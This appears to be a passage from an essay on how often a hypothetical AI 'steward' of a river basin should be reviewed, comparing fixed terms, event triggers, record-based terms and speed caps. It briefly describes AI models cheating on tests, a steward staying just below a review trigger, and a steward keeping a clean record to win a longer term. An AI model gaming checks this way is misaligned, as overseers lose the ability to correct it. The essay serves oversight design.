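| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's testing of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | 1.1 times |
| French election after a dissolution, at the earliest | 20 days | 1.1 times |
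| End of the Hugging Face attack to full reports | 44 days | 1.3 times |
| METR's study inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Opening of the Medicare files to the hearing | 110 days | 1.9 times |
| Australian referendum after parliament's vote | 2 to 6 months | 1.4 to 2.8 times |
| Chernobyl to the notification convention | 5 months | 2.4 times |
| Iran-Contra inquiry | Just over 10 months | 6 times |
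| Watergate committee | Nearly 17 months | 18 times |
| Intelsat talks to an agreed text | 27 months | About 110 times |

All the technical examinations finished within one doubling. Most of the political processes didn't, and the exceptions were elections held at short notice. An election can be quick because voters choose between candidates and don't have to agree on a text.

### What holds a review up

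Extra resources would do least to shorten the time that voters, legislators and negotiators need to hear arguments and consult one another. People could amend a constitution to allow a referendum after two weeks, but voters would then have less chance to understand the question. Suppose the countries spent 11 weeks examining the steward, as METR did at Anthropic, and then held a referendum after the two-month Australian minimum. The review would take about four and a half months, compared with three in the river-basin example. With a one-year term, it would have to start after about seven and a half months, so the steward's conduct in the last third of the term would go unexamined until the next renewal.

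Much of the remaining time is lost for reasons other than deliberation. The 84 days in the Medicare case came from a lack of information. Access also limited the study of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions as a way to avoid showing rivals how to go faster. A public steward would have fewer commercial secrets, but some records, such as the locations of vulnerable dams, would still be sensitive.

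Few people do this reviewing. Four researchers carried out the study of Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit. METR says it sometimes skips models because of its limited capacity. More staff would help with that, but would help less with a single review that has to follow one chain of reasoning from start to finish. Money alone does not remove the problem either, since Anthropic's own bottleneck is now human review of code, according to The Decoder.

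Better tools could save more of the time spent on routine testing. METR takes a week or two to do runs that should take a day, and it needed new tasks before it could test the strongest models properly. Testing also takes more work when models cheat, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also had trouble interpreting the evidence, and better tools and access might not fix that. Its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and saw the evidence that was redacted for the public. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Reviewers of a superintelligence would probably face more ambiguous evidence, and would have to decide how long to keep debating it before they voted.

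## Reviews triggered by events, and other ways round a fixed calendar

Any fixed term depends on a forecast of how fast the steward and the basin will change. The river-basin countries could rely less on that forecast if they reviewed the steward after certain events, based the term's length on the steward's record, set a separate term for each of its powers, reviewed it faster, or slowed it down.

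### Correcting on an event

Control engineers have calculated how much better it can be to correct a system in response to events than on fixed dates. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analyses a quantity that drifts at random while a controller tries to keep it at zero. The controller corrects it either at regular intervals or only when it has moved a set distance from zero.

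In the river basin, the quantity could be the gap between the water the steward hands out and the water the river can spare. Suppose the gap starts at zero, is as likely to rise as to fall at any moment, and has a standard deviation of one percentage point after a year. If the countries reset it to zero every January, its expected square rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the year and averages 1/2. If they instead reset it whenever it reaches one point in either direction, they still reset it once a year on average, but the average square is only 1/6. With a wider limit, they could match the accuracy of the January rule with one correction every three years on average. The January rule is less efficient because it resets the gap even when it is small and leaves a large gap alone until the date arrives.

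Åström and Bernhardsson also report an advantage of 4.7 instead of 3, but that comparison changes how corrections are made as well as when. The advantage is larger for unstable systems, in which a deviation grows on its own, especially when corrections are far apart. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements and proves that, for a single drifting quantity, no other event rule with the same average number of corrections does better.

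An event rule needs somebody to watch the quantity almost constantly. If the countries measured the gap only once a month, its average square would rise from 0.17 to about 0.23, which is still less than half the figure for the January rule. So measurement has to take little effort, as it does with wells, even if reviews take a lot.

The advantage also shrinks when one review covers many things. If a review resets n independent quantities that drift equally fast, and the countries start it when the quantities' combined deviation gets too large, the advantage is 1 + 2/n, which is 3 for one quantity and 1.2 for ten. Event triggers therefore suit a narrow review, such as one of the aquifer model, better than a renewal that covers everything the steward does.

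### Compute, months and thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic has used both event triggers and fixed time limits to schedule tests of its own models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company checks models for dangerous abilities and what it does when it finds them. The first version, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger and lengthened the time limit to six months.

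Under steady growth, the three-month limit would nearly always have come first, since effective compute would have to grow 256-fold in a year to quadruple every three months. With the six-month limit, 16-fold annual growth would be enough for compute to quadruple within the limit. The compute trigger mainly protected against a sudden jump, such as an unusually large training run.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.0 on 24 February. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. The policy also includes a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments. He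 thinks its most important parts are the regular reports, the list of goals, and the points at which executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a big advance in capability. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of updates.

The policy shows two difficulties with triggers. The first is measurement. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that the company is increasingly unsure how to measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a trigger is useless if nobody can tell when it has fired. The second is Madison's worry about who can change the term. Anthropic can revise the policy that binds it, and did so four more times between April and July. A treaty should let the countries, but never the steward, adjust a trigger.

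### A convention when AI crosses a threshold

William MacAskill, who proposed the five-year interim stage for an AGI project, has also sketched an arrangement with no fixed date. In a note that Forethought published as work in progress, he suggests that experts should define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. A panel of experts would use benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators to decide whether AI had crossed it. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for a month when that happened, and to hold a convention during the pause. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates. The convention would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

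MacAskill wants the threshold to come before any country has overwhelming power, but late enough for politicians to see what is coming and use AI to help decide what to do. He argues that the threshold would turn a gradual acceleration into a definite moment, making it easier for politicians to act. The same is true of a steward, because if its influence grew by a few percent a month, there might never be a month when a legislature felt it had to respond.

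He accepts that the plan works only if the explosion happens at medium speed. If it took days or weeks, it could be over before the delegates arrived, though countries could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance that the pause would start at once. If it took decades, ordinary politics would be enough. In a comment on the note, a reader warns that people might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that were building up gradually.

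### Who measures the trigger

A steward that knew the trigger could stay just below it. If it kept the gap in the earlier example at 0.9 points, where one point would start a review, the average squared gap would be 0.81, worse than the 0.5 that honest drift produces under the January rule, and no review would ever start. The steward might do this without meaning any harm, taking the threshold as the limit of what the countries would accept, as many drivers do with a speed limit.

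Expert judgment is harder to game than a numerical trigger, because the steward can't be sure what will prompt a review. But the steward may supply most of the experts' evidence, so the countries should measure the triggering quantities with instruments that the steward doesn't run. They should also set a latest date for the next review. If the gap drifted at random, it would go three years without reaching one point only about 3 percent of the time. A steward that kept reaching a three-year limit without triggering an earlier review would be either unusually good at its job or unusually careful to avoid the trigger, and reviewers would have reason to find out which.

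People affected by an institution can also trigger a review. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a European Union rule that allows this. If national parliaments with at least a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a draft law covers something countries could do for themselves, the European Commission must reconsider it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because governments didn't support the proposal, and the rule would have let it go ahead. Critics also complain that the parliaments mostly attacked the proposal's merits, which the rule doesn't cover.

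In the basin, a petition from a third of the districts could start a review. This would catch harms that no instrument measures. A steward could still avoid a review by keeping just over two thirds of the districts content at the expense of the others, so the countries might also let a smaller number of badly affected districts start one.

Triggers also tend to start reviews at bad times. A drought lowers the wells no matter who sets the quotas, and the countries would then have to review the steward just when they were busiest and most dependent on it. They could instead start collecting evidence when the trigger is met and vote a few months later.

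### Terms that lengthen with a good record

The countries could also use a record to avoid guessing. They could start with a short term and lengthen it each time a review found nothing wrong, using the inspection formula to work out how fast the term should grow.

Suppose that, before the steward starts, the countries' guess about its errors is worth as much as having watched it for two and a half years and seen one. Their estimate of the error rate is then 1/2.5, or 0.4 a year. After t more years without an error it falls to 1/(2.5 + t). With the earlier costs, in which a renewal costs 1 unit and an error costs 20 a year, the best term is

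√((2.5 + t)/10).

The term that the evidence supports starts at six months, reaches one year after 7.5 clean years, and reaches two years only after 37.5 clean years. If the countries instead doubled the term after every clean review, from six months to one year, then two, then four, the next term would be eight years. Only 7.5 years would have passed by then, and the evidence would support a term of only one year. If reviews found only one error in four, each clean year would count for a quarter as much, and doubling the first term would be justified only after 30 years of clean reviews.

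England tried something similar with schools. From 2012 to 2020, the government exempted schools rated outstanding, the top grade, from routine inspection. In the first full year after the exemption ended, the inspectorate, Ofsted, gave full inspections to about 370 of these schools, and more than four in five lost the rating. Most fell by one grade. Ofsted had started with the schools that had gone longest without inspection, and had changed its criteria in the meantime, so the figure probably exaggerates the decline, but it still suggests that a good rating goes out of date.

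An upgrade could make a steward's record out of date, because it could produce a system that had never faced a review. The countries would have to return to the first short term after each major upgrade or forbid upgrades between renewals. Lengthening terms help with honest mistakes, but they don't protect against a steward that wants a long term for bad reasons, because it would keep a clean record until it got one.

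### Different terms for different powers

The countries could also give each power its own term. The table applies the inspection formula to three parts of the mandate, assuming one error every ten years in each. The figures are invented and use the same units as before.

| Part of the mandate | Cost of one renewal | Harm from an error, per year | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing wells in an emergency | 0.25 | 80 | 3 months |
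| Setting quotas | 1 | 20 | 1 year |
| The basic charter, with the steward's purpose and the procedure for removing it | 4 | 5 | 4 years |

The countries then lose 2 units a year on each part, or 6 in all. With a single term for everything, the best length would be a year, and they would lose 10.5. A joint review might be less of a burden than three separate ones, but the single term would do better only if that burden were less than a third of the three combined. A three-month term for emergency closures also works only if people can review those closures in a few weeks. That seems possible, since there would be few of them and each would leave a record.

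This design depends on keeping the powers separate. Rost names three ways a very capable authority's powers tend to spread. Legislatures see it perform well and give it more tasks, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because the action worked. Many problems also cross the boundaries between tasks. For example, a steward that sets quotas all year can achieve most of the effect of an emergency closure by setting some quotas to zero. The countries would need a rule that made any quota cut above a certain size subject to the short term.

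More renewal dates also give countries more chances to demand concessions, as Russia did over aid to Syria. The countries could limit this by letting the short-term powers lapse without affecting the charter.

### Leaving decisions for later

Lawyers have long had to write agreements for circumstances nobody can foresee. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* describes five of their tools for people who want to make agreements before advanced AI arrives. Its main conclusion is that such agreements last better if the parties bind themselves now to accept certain decisions later, when they will know more, and set limits on those decisions in advance.

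The simplest way round a fixed calendar is an *option*, a promise to keep an offer open. The treaty could let a simple majority of the countries extend the mandate by one year on its existing terms. The countries could then take more time over a difficult renewal without the mandate lapsing. But they could only accept or decline the extension, so an option doesn't help if they want different terms.

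*Impossibility doctrines* release people from a contract when an event occurs that the contract assumed would not. Courts apply them narrowly. In an example from a standard American legal text, a shipper who had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat fee still had to deliver after war closed the Suez Canal and lengthened the voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. International law similarly lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but O'Keefe quotes a scholar who knew of no court case in which a state had used this doctrine successfully. So countries that signed a ten-year mandate shouldn't expect a court to release them if AI changed beyond recognition after three years, and would need to write their own escape clause into the mandate.

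A *standard* is a deliberately loose requirement, such as "best efforts", whose meaning people settle later. Courts will enforce one only if they have something to measure it against. One American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill", because the book trade had known norms. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because nothing showed how much effort was enough. A treaty that told a steward to manage the river "prudently" would have the same problem, since no profession of stewards would exist for comparison. The countries could solve it by listing examples of conduct they would count as prudent or imprudent.

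*Renegotiation clauses* oblige the parties to talk again when a stated event occurs. O'Keefe warns that one side may have become much stronger by then. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that if both sides know when an agreement will expire, they may race to be stronger on that date. Agreements in stages can still be useful, according to the paper. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove, and this may have made the treaty possible.

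O'Keefe's remedy for a shift in power is to penalize the stronger side if talks fail. Suppose an upstream country would gain 5 units if a treaty lapsed, and the countries downstream would lose 10. The upstream country could then demand large concessions for its vote. If the treaty made it pay 8 units into a common fund whenever it blocked a renewal, it would lose 3 by refusing and so have a reason to agree. This works only if someone can make the stronger country pay.

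The last tool is to let a third party decide. O'Keefe describes the dispute boards used on large construction projects, which usually consist of three neutral experts whom the parties choose at the start. Because the experts already know the project, they can settle disagreements quickly, and the parties can agree that a ruling binds them until a court or arbitrator says otherwise. The drawbacks are the cost of keeping experts on call, the limited time they have to examine evidence, and their tendency to choose a compromise between the two sides' positions.

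### Standing reviewers and AI help

A standing board could shorten reviews of a steward for the same reason. Its members would already know the basin and the records, and would not have to spend weeks getting access. The inspection model showed how useful this is once a steward works quickly. The steward would have years to learn what the board's members notice, but the countries could limit this by replacing one member a year.

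AI tools could save more time by reading the records, since a steward might produce more in a day than a board could read in a year. Rost's main argument bears directly on whether the resulting verdict would still be a human one. He argues that three of the safeguards people rely on would fail together under a superintelligence:

1. *Legitimacy.* On the philosopher John Rawls's account, governments should use power only for reasons that citizens can understand and could accept. Citizens can't accept reasons they are unable to follow.
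2. *Accountability.* Overseers have to see what an institution does, make it justify itself and impose penalties. They can't weigh a justification that is beyond them.
3. *Non-domination.* For the philosopher Philip Pettit, a ruler who could interfere with people arbitrarily dominates them even if it never does so, unless they can effectively contest its decisions. They can't do that if they can't tell which decisions are arbitrary.

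In human institutions, one safeguard can fail while another holds. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and appoint new ones. All three safeguards depend on people's judgment, however, and Rost argues that they stayed independent in the past only because rulers and the people they ruled had roughly similar minds. If he is right, a shorter term does little good by itself, because each extra review requires the same judgment that people lack.

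Whether AI reviewers could restore that capacity depends on why people lack it. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to see, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. AI reviewers could help a great deal with opacity. If one traced a bad quota to a faulty rainfall figure, a hydrologist could check the figure, and people would again be judging the steward, with better tools. If no human could follow the reasoning, the reviewers could report only that it was sound, and people would have to take their word for it. The reviewers would have replaced human judgment, and citizens would find them as hard to follow as the steward.

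Even then, AI reviewers might make the steward safer, since a system of similar ability could catch errors that people would miss. Rost suggests using several systems that check one another, mainly so that government doesn't depend on a single one. How much this helps depends on how different the systems are. If three reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors and miss them independently, only 2.7 percent of errors get past all three. If they each still catch 70 percent but a fifth of all errors are ones none of them can detect, about 20 percent get past all three. Systems trained by similar methods on similar data could easily share a blind spot that large, and the steward might share it too.

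Rost also suggests limiting such a system to areas in which people can judge it by results. River management fits this limit fairly well, because a farmer can see that a well has run dry without understanding the model behind the quota. A steward whose job was to prevent wars would be much harder to judge, since years of peace might have happened without it.

### Holding the steward back

If people can't review faster, they can make the steward wait. The countries could let it change any quota by up to 5 percent without approval and require reviewers to approve anything larger. They would also need to limit the total change, because a 5 percent rise every month comes to about 80 percent in a year. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model, whose steps looked acceptable one at a time.

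Holding steps for review delays good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose the steward proposes 20 large steps a year, of which 19 are good and one is harmful, and each review takes three months. The countries lose a quarter of a year's benefit on each good step, or 4.75 years of one step's benefit in total. Holding all 20 is worthwhile only if reviewers catch the harmful step and its damage would have been at least 4.75 times the yearly benefit of a good step. This favours holding the few steps that could do great or irreversible damage, such as licensing more pumping from an aquifer that might collapse, and letting the rest go ahead.

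A cap on speed is a broader measure. In the inspection model, the countries lose 79 units a year if the steward becomes ten times faster and reviews take place every three months. If they limited the steward to twice its original speed, the best term would be six months and they would lose 6 units a year. The cap would be a mistake if the extra speed were worth more to them than the 73 units a year it saved.

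A cap on capability growth would limit how much the steward could change during a term. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that leading developers, backed by a new international organisation, might agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. They didn't propose a figure. If the limit were one doubling a year, a steward could become at most four times as capable over a two-year term, compared with 64 times if its capability doubled every four months.

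Nobody can measure capability well enough to enforce such a limit. With estimates as uncertain as METR's time horizons, an inspector might not be able to tell one doubling from three. Compute is easier to measure, because data centres use a lot of chips and electricity, but a developer that found better training methods could keep improving its models within a fixed compute allowance.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, revived the idea of a slower pace. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the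 same. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had held back a model of its own. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Critics most often object that rivals may not slow down. MacAskill takes this objection seriously for his own proposed one-month pause, which he thinks is feasible only if the leading country is well over a month ahead. A pause also gives trailing countries another month to steal the leader's models. He replies that a country would gain more by joining the convention than by aggression, but this is his judgment about what governments would want, and no government has had to make that choice.

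The river-basin countries would face less of this pressure, because no rival is racing them to set quotas on their river. But they would feel it if a neighbouring basin let its steward run at full speed and drew away farmers and investment. A limit on speed would then be hardest to keep when the neighbour's steward was doing well, though its reviewers might not yet have found its mistakes.
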